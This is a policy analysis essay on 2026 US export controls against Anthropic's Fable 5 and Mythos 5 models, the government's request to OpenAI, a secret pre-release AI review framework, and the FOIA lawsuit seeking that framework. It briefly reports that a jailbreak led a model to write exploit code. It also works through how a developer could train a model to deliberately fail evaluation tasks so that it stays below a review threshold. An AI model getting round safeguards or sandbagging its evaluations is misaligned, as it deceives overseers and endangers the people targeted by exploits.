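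Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards, and the government heard about it. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic's public statements dispute how serious the flaw was but don't mention that request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight completed it.

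At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, was that Anthropic get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

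The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Citing a customer's lawsuit, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) alleges that the department gave the company ninety minutes to comply. Rozenshtein wrote only that the models went offline "within hours". The shutdown also locked out Britain's AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time.

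On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, where he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the licence terms and to change the list "at any time". The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

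By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers did not fully share the alarm that led the department to act.

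### The request to OpenAI

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

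OpenAI described the government's role differently in private and in public. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, quotes Altman telling staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The index of withheld White House records fits Altman's description better, since officials sent their first message clearing partners the day before the preview began.

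OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It agreed because it saw a limited preview as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

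Lutnick had used very different language about Anthropic a week earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes his post that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Fable 5 was under a licence requirement and its return needed approval, while no comparable order stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

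### How an export control can reach an online model

American export controls cover technical information as well as physical goods. Under the *deemed-export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but export controls had never before restricted access to an AI model.

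Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the department might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any use of it. Suppose a Canadian in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code.

A control on the weights would not affect her, because they never leave Anthropic's servers. It would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some of those needed to fix the flaw.

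A control on outputs might cover an answer that tells her how to attack a system, since the regulations define "technology" broadly enough to include such information. Most answers don't contain it, so to justify cutting her off completely, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones.

A control on access would apply to a foreign user regardless of what she asked the model. Anthropic understood the order this way, and this reading is the hardest to defend in court because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

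Rozenshtein still thought that the government had a plausible legal framework. In the passage that Bloomberg quoted, Lutnick restricted the export of "the Mythos or Fable models" without saying whether letting someone use a model online counts as exporting it. Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that it doesn't, but the company would have risked criminal penalties if they were wrong. Most companies that get such a letter on a Friday evening would probably do as Anthropic did.

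A customer, Legion LegalTech, did challenge the order. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

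Legion dropped the suit once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. The same thing could easily happen again, because the government can lift a control faster than a court can decide a case.

Developers can prepare for another such order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. With reliable checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, though it would still have lost its foreign customers and the help of its foreign staff.

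### The argument that review is a licence in effect

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Protect Democracy's complaint describes a "de facto regulatory regime". The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so the argument has to rest on what officials do. It goes roughly like this:

1. The government can stop or restrict a release by means outside the framework.
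2. It has already done so.
3. A company that declines review runs a greater risk that it will do so again.
4. Review therefore works as a condition of release, whatever the order says.

The government's power to restrict a release is fairly clear in practice, though its legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic's most capable public model was offline for about 19 days, and a later court victory would not have recovered the lost business. But an export control is weaker than a ban, because a company that could identify its American users could keep selling to them.

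The government has restricted models, but the two June cases differ in ways that weaken the argument. Commerce used legal force against Anthropic after the release. Officials approached OpenAI before the release and only made a request. Both cases came before the framework, so neither shows how officials treat a company that declines to take part in it. VandeHei's report of several rejected or withdrawn models could be better evidence if the models' names and the reasons come out.

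The claim that declining review increases the risk has the least support. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5 before launch, and the department restricted it anyway. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's offence was refusing a request to fix or withdraw a model, not refusing a test. Amazon's researchers, rather than government testers, found the flaw, though government testing could arguably increase the risk too by giving officials evidence of danger. A company that declines government testing still can't stop its customers and rivals from testing its models.

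The comparison with OpenAI is also unreliable, because OpenAI may have been treated more gently either because it cooperated or because the administration was hostile to Anthropic in particular. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

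The best evidence for a link between review and release is that Anthropic offered more review while under a legal restriction, and the government lifted the restriction. In the letter that allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases. When the department lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic promised "expanded early access" to future models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

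But Lutnick gave a different reason for loosening the controls, saying that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic also described its promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of testing with the government. It had favoured compulsory outside testing before the letter arrived, so it might well have promised much the same without pressure.

Even a modest risk of a shutdown could make refusing review the worse choice. Suppose that review delays a launch by 13 days, the gap between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release, and that a shutdown lasts 19 days, as Fable 5's did. Suppose each day of shutdown also does the company five times as much harm as a day of delay, because customers have already built products on the model. A shutdown would then do as much harm as 95 days of delay (19 × 5), compared with 13 for review. The company should accept review if declining would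 raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 13/95, or about 14 percentage points. If a day of shutdown did no more harm than a day of delay, the threshold would be 13/19, or about 68 points.

The multiple of five is invented, and nobody outside the government knows how much declining changes the risk. But the calculation shows why one use of the power could influence other companies for a long time. They may agree to evaluations because the risk of a shutdown has risen enough to worry them, even if they still think one is unlikely. The quick withdrawal of the controls offers developers some reassurance, since they can expect a shutdown to last weeks instead of years. It also makes the power easier to use again, because officials have seen that they can impose a control on a Friday and lift it before a judge rules.

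Companies have their own reasons to accept testing and to release models slowly, so a restricted launch doesn't prove coercion. Anthropic itself chose to withhold Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI wrote that uncertainty about GPT-5.6's abilities was one reason for its phased release, alongside the government's request. In September it again started with select customers when it released GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026; Geo News, *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra is good enough at hacking that a phased launch would make sense even if no official had asked for one.

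The argument therefore fits some of the events in June well but fits the framework less well. Anthropic was subject to an actual licence requirement for 18 days. OpenAI could legally refuse but had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. The order sets no penalty for a company that declines a 30-day review today, and the risk of declining is inferred from these two unusual cases.

### Contracts, secrets, customers and lawsuits

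Federal contracts are the best-documented source of pressure apart from export controls, though the documented dispute was not about testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

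On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

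Courts have since disagreed about what the government could legally do. On 27 August the California court held that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, but accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a similar designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

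Officials used contracts to punish Anthropic for refusing their terms, and they might do the same to a developer that refused a test. But Anthropic survived, and by August the government was discussing how to work with it on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

Access to classified information about threats is a possible but more speculative incentive. A developer would benefit from knowing which foreign intelligence services were trying to steal its models. But the order doesn't promise such warnings in return for taking part, and companies can get access to classified information in other ways. Well before the framework existed, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting so that it could support classified government projects.

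Customers suffer when a model disappears, as Legion's case shows, but it is less certain that they will avoid models the government hasn't reviewed. A bank planning to build its fraud detection on a new model might reasonably ask the developer whether officials have raised any concerns. But Fable 5 had been through government testing, so a careful bank would want a second supplier whether or not its main model had been reviewed.

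The risk of lawsuits could make companies more or less willing to be tested. If a developer declined a free government test and criminals then used its model to rob a bank, the bank's lawyers would bring up the refusal at trial. But if a company takes the test and ignores a warning it produces, that can also count against the company.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share information about software flaws. This documented legal benefit applies to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, not to model review. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes a senior official who said that without those protections the effort was "fundamentally challenged". When the group sued in September, Congress had extended the protections only to the end of that month.

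In its August request for records, Protect Democracy also raised the concern that political donations could affect how officials treated AI developers. It cited *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes, but it didn't identify a case of such favouritism involving an AI developer. A company might still feel the pressure, because it can't see the criteria officials use and so can't rule favouritism out.

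### Refusals so far, and the evidence that would settle the question

The closest thing to a reported case of a company releasing a model against official advice involves the same Anthropic models. AllThings.How, a minor technology site, states that the administration tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing its model. If better sources confirmed this, the argument about licensing would be much stronger, because the company would have ignored officials and then received a legal order three days after the launch. Sacks also describes a refusal, but it came after the release.

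Some developers may also have ignored the administration's request to pause their encryption-related mathematics. Refusals to be tested are even harder to count, because the White House has not disclosed which companies have agreed to the framework, and a company that declined would have little reason to announce it.

The most useful evidence would be a case in which a developer openly declined review of a highly capable model and then released it. If officials did nothing in that case or the next one, the framework would look voluntary in practice. If they imposed export controls within days, the refusal might not be the reason, because officials might also have found a specific danger that would have led them to restrict the model even if its developer had taken part. A fair comparison would need two companies with similar models and flaws, only one of which had accepted review.

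Documents could settle the question sooner. An email in which an official offered to leave a company's foreign customers alone if it submitted its next model would nearly prove that licensing exists in practice. So would a written condition in the agreement that ended Anthropic's controls. A court ruling that online use is not an export would take away the government's most effective known method, though officials could still use contracts or ask Congress for a new law.

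## Why the framework is unpublished, and what follows

Officials have shared the contents of the seven-page framework only with selected companies. The arguments about this are easier to follow if one separates three things officials could keep secret: the test tasks, the threshold for coverage and the procedure. The procedure covers who does what and when, such as which office a company contacts, how long it waits for an answer, what access it gives and who sees the results.

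The June order calls for a classified benchmarking process, which covers the tasks and the threshold. The order doesn't classify the framework, which presumably contains most of the procedure, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework either. Axios reported that policymakers had expected to see the details.

### Reasons to keep each part secret

The case for hiding the tasks is very strong. A model can learn published answers in training, and a developer that knew the tasks might want its model to fail some of them, because being covered brings extra work and perhaps a delay. Suppose the threshold is 60% of 40 tasks and a model can solve 26. If the developer trains it to fail three of those, its score falls to 57.5% and it is not covered, although it is just as dangerous as before.

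Secrecy keeps adversaries from learning the threshold and developers from aiming just below it, but the threshold will be hard to hide from companies that take part often. If a company submits models that scored 40%, 50% and 60% on its own hacking tests, and the NSA says that only the last meets the threshold, the company can guess that the threshold corresponds to a score between 50% and 60%. A start-up with one model can't do this, so over time a secret threshold would favour the developers that already deal with the government most.

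Concerns about cheating and developers' secrets give officials little reason to hide the procedure. Knowing which office to contact doesn't help a company train a model to cheat on the evaluation. Developers' secrets do need protection, but they are mostly facts about particular models and customers, which a general description of the review can leave out.

The best argument for hiding parts of the procedure is probably that they could help a spy steal a model. If the framework describes where the government stores a model and how it logs access, officials could reasonably redact those passages. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests a broader argument, that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check and what they don't. It also gives the obvious reply that an attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review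 and how long it takes.

### What officials have said

Officials have said little publicly about why the framework is unpublished. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked the White House for its reasons but got no response. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, even though they didn't intend to publish it. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else.

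The government gave formal reasons only on 30 October, in response to a lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited confidential business information and the privacy of internal and legal discussions. Officials may have had in mind the arguments above about theft and adversaries, but that is an inference.

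### The campaign for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". This request may cover more than the procedure, since "standards" could include the threshold.

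Some of the signatories want opposite things from AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours stricter, enforceable rules. It wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The R Street Institute also signed, and its fellow Adam Thierer thinks the government is already doing too much. He told Semafor that the administration seemed destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

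Thierer has a point about arbitrariness. Biden's officials published their compute threshold and asked for comments on their draft reporting rule, so a company could at least tell whether the rule would cover it. It is harder to say whether the new system is more burdensome, because it imposes no legal duty and outsiders can't see what the government asks of companies that volunteer.

### Who is affected

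Developers that missed the August briefing have the clearest complaint, because it is hard to volunteer for a framework they can't read. Reports conflict on how many companies this affects. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions, while Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the briefing. No developer has publicly shown that it lost money or delayed a model because it lacked the text. The harm is probably slight for most small companies, since their models are far below the threshold. It would be larger for a company about to reach the frontier, which has to plan a launch around rules that its established rivals have read and it hasn't.

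Makers of open-weight models know only from leaks that they are exempt. Nolan notes that the exemption could help those trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. There is no public evidence yet that customers have moved to government-reviewed closed models, which some of these companies feared would happen. Publishing the framework wouldn't change the exemption, but it would give these companies better evidence of it to show investors than a newspaper report.

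Protect Democracy, the group that sued for the framework, describes a different harm to customers in its complaint. It says a business can't tell whether its competitors or suppliers have early access to a model it lacks. Access is certainly unequal, since the government's own index lists messages clearing trusted partners, but nobody has measured how much this harms those left out. Publishing the procedure would only partly help them, because they still wouldn't know who the partners were. Apart from commercial confidentiality, there is a fair reason to withhold those names, since thieves could use a list of organisations holding an unreleased hacking model to find places to steal it from.

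Outside evaluators say they may be duplicating the government's work or missing gaps in it. The complaint argues that after the Hugging Face break-in, evaluators couldn't know whether the framework tests for that kind of failure. The lawsuit might not solve this problem, because Protect Democracy isn't asking to see the classified benchmarking process. Any NSA tests of hundreds of agents working together would probably be part of that process.

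Evaluators have lost more from CAISI's pause in publishing than from the missing framework. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the pause was meant to last while the government implemented the June order, but it continued into November. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools because AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. Taylor set up CAISI and now runs an AI company. His proposal would suit safeguard tests and general benchmarks better than the NSA's tasks.

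The evidence of harm to allied governments is weaker. Axios wrote that allies would be left guessing, but when it asked for comment, the European Union declined and Britain didn't respond. Britain's AI Security Institute was still testing OpenAI's newest model in November, so it evidently has its own access. A country without such an institute would have more reason to worry, especially if it depends on American models and doesn't know whether it could qualify as a trusted partner.

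Congress may have the most to lose, since its members are writing bills to replace or formalise a system whose rules most of them apparently haven't seen. Representative Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But Congress has more power to get the text than anyone else outside the executive branch. The Freedom of Information Act explicitly gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, and a committee can issue a subpoena or read a secret document in closed session. The new Congress could therefore seek the seven pages in January without waiting for Protect Democracy to win.

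### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, three days after the briefing, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Act lets anyone ask for federal records but allows agencies to withhold certain kinds. The group wanted the framework's text, the terms of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, and the participants and legal basis of both. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) reproduces the requests' wording.

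It also asked the agencies to hurry, and by law they had ten days to decide whether to do so. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days to answer the request because of limited resources. The science office said it couldn't accept requests sent as attachments and asked for the text to be pasted into an email. The other two agencies had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September.

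Protect Democracy sued that day in the federal district court in Washington. It wanted the agencies to prove by 15 September that they had searched properly, and to hand over by 30 September everything they couldn't lawfully withhold. In a separate motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would make the agencies act before the case ended. It argued for speed because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the reviews could be out of date by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. The complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

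The science office responded first, with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly all of them. Readers could learn little except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had been part of the conversation.

On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still asked for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE and the legal basis for both, and it added documents identifying the trusted partners. It dropped its direct request for the names of participating companies, so even if it wins everything it asked for, the documents might not show who had agreed to the framework.

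The government responded by letter on 30 October, withholding every record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The letter covered all four agencies, and officials asserted that they couldn't separate out any part for release. They cited three exemptions for withholding the framework itself.

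The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the official was speaking loosely or someone classified the document later, which the rules sometimes allow. The government might also have classified only a few passages, but then it should be able to release the rest.

For the second exemption, officials cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. The act seems better suited to companies' reports of software flaws than to rules that officials wrote themselves.

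The third exemption protects internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. Courts generally don't let agencies use the protection for deliberations to withhold a final policy they already apply. The government would have a better case if the framework were still a draft. In August Forlini thought it might be, but the White House had already announced that the framework was complete.

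The index lists only one record on the framework's legal basis, a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and officials withheld it too. The index lists no later memo that names a statute supporting the framework, and no record described as setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

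Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions as of 6 November. A judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding, but courts usually defer heavily to officials on national security.

### Publishing the procedure and protecting the tests

The government can publish a testing procedure without revealing the test itself, as it did for airport baggage scanners. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify explosives detectors before requiring airlines to use them. In 1993 the agency published its certification criteria in the Federal Register but kept the types and amounts of explosive, and the detection rates a machine had to achieve, classified. Manufacturers with the right clearances could get the classified details. The Transportation Security Administration now sets the requirements, and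 a Homeland Security laboratory in New Jersey does the testing.

This arrangement has also allowed some outside scrutiny. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, publicly reported that some airport scanners were still set to detect explosives at the levels required in 1998. The report did not disclose what scanners with these outdated settings could miss.

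Under a similar design for AI, the government would publish the office to contact, a deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, the kinds of access evaluators need, the rules for protecting the model and the criteria for trusted partners. The NSA would keep its tasks and exact threshold classified, and might release old tasks once every leading model could solve them and software companies had fixed the flaws they exploit. The government could also publish yearly totals of how many models it had reviewed and how long the reviews took, so outsiders could check whether it was meeting its deadlines.

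The comparison has limits. Explosives change slowly, while a hacking test can become too easy within months, so the NSA would have to replace its tasks far more often than the scanner laboratory does. But it could keep the same contact office and reply deadline. Scanner makers also have a strong reason to accept the procedure, because they can't sell their machines for checked baggage at American airports without certification. AI developers can sell a model without any review, so some might stop volunteering if they disliked the published terms.
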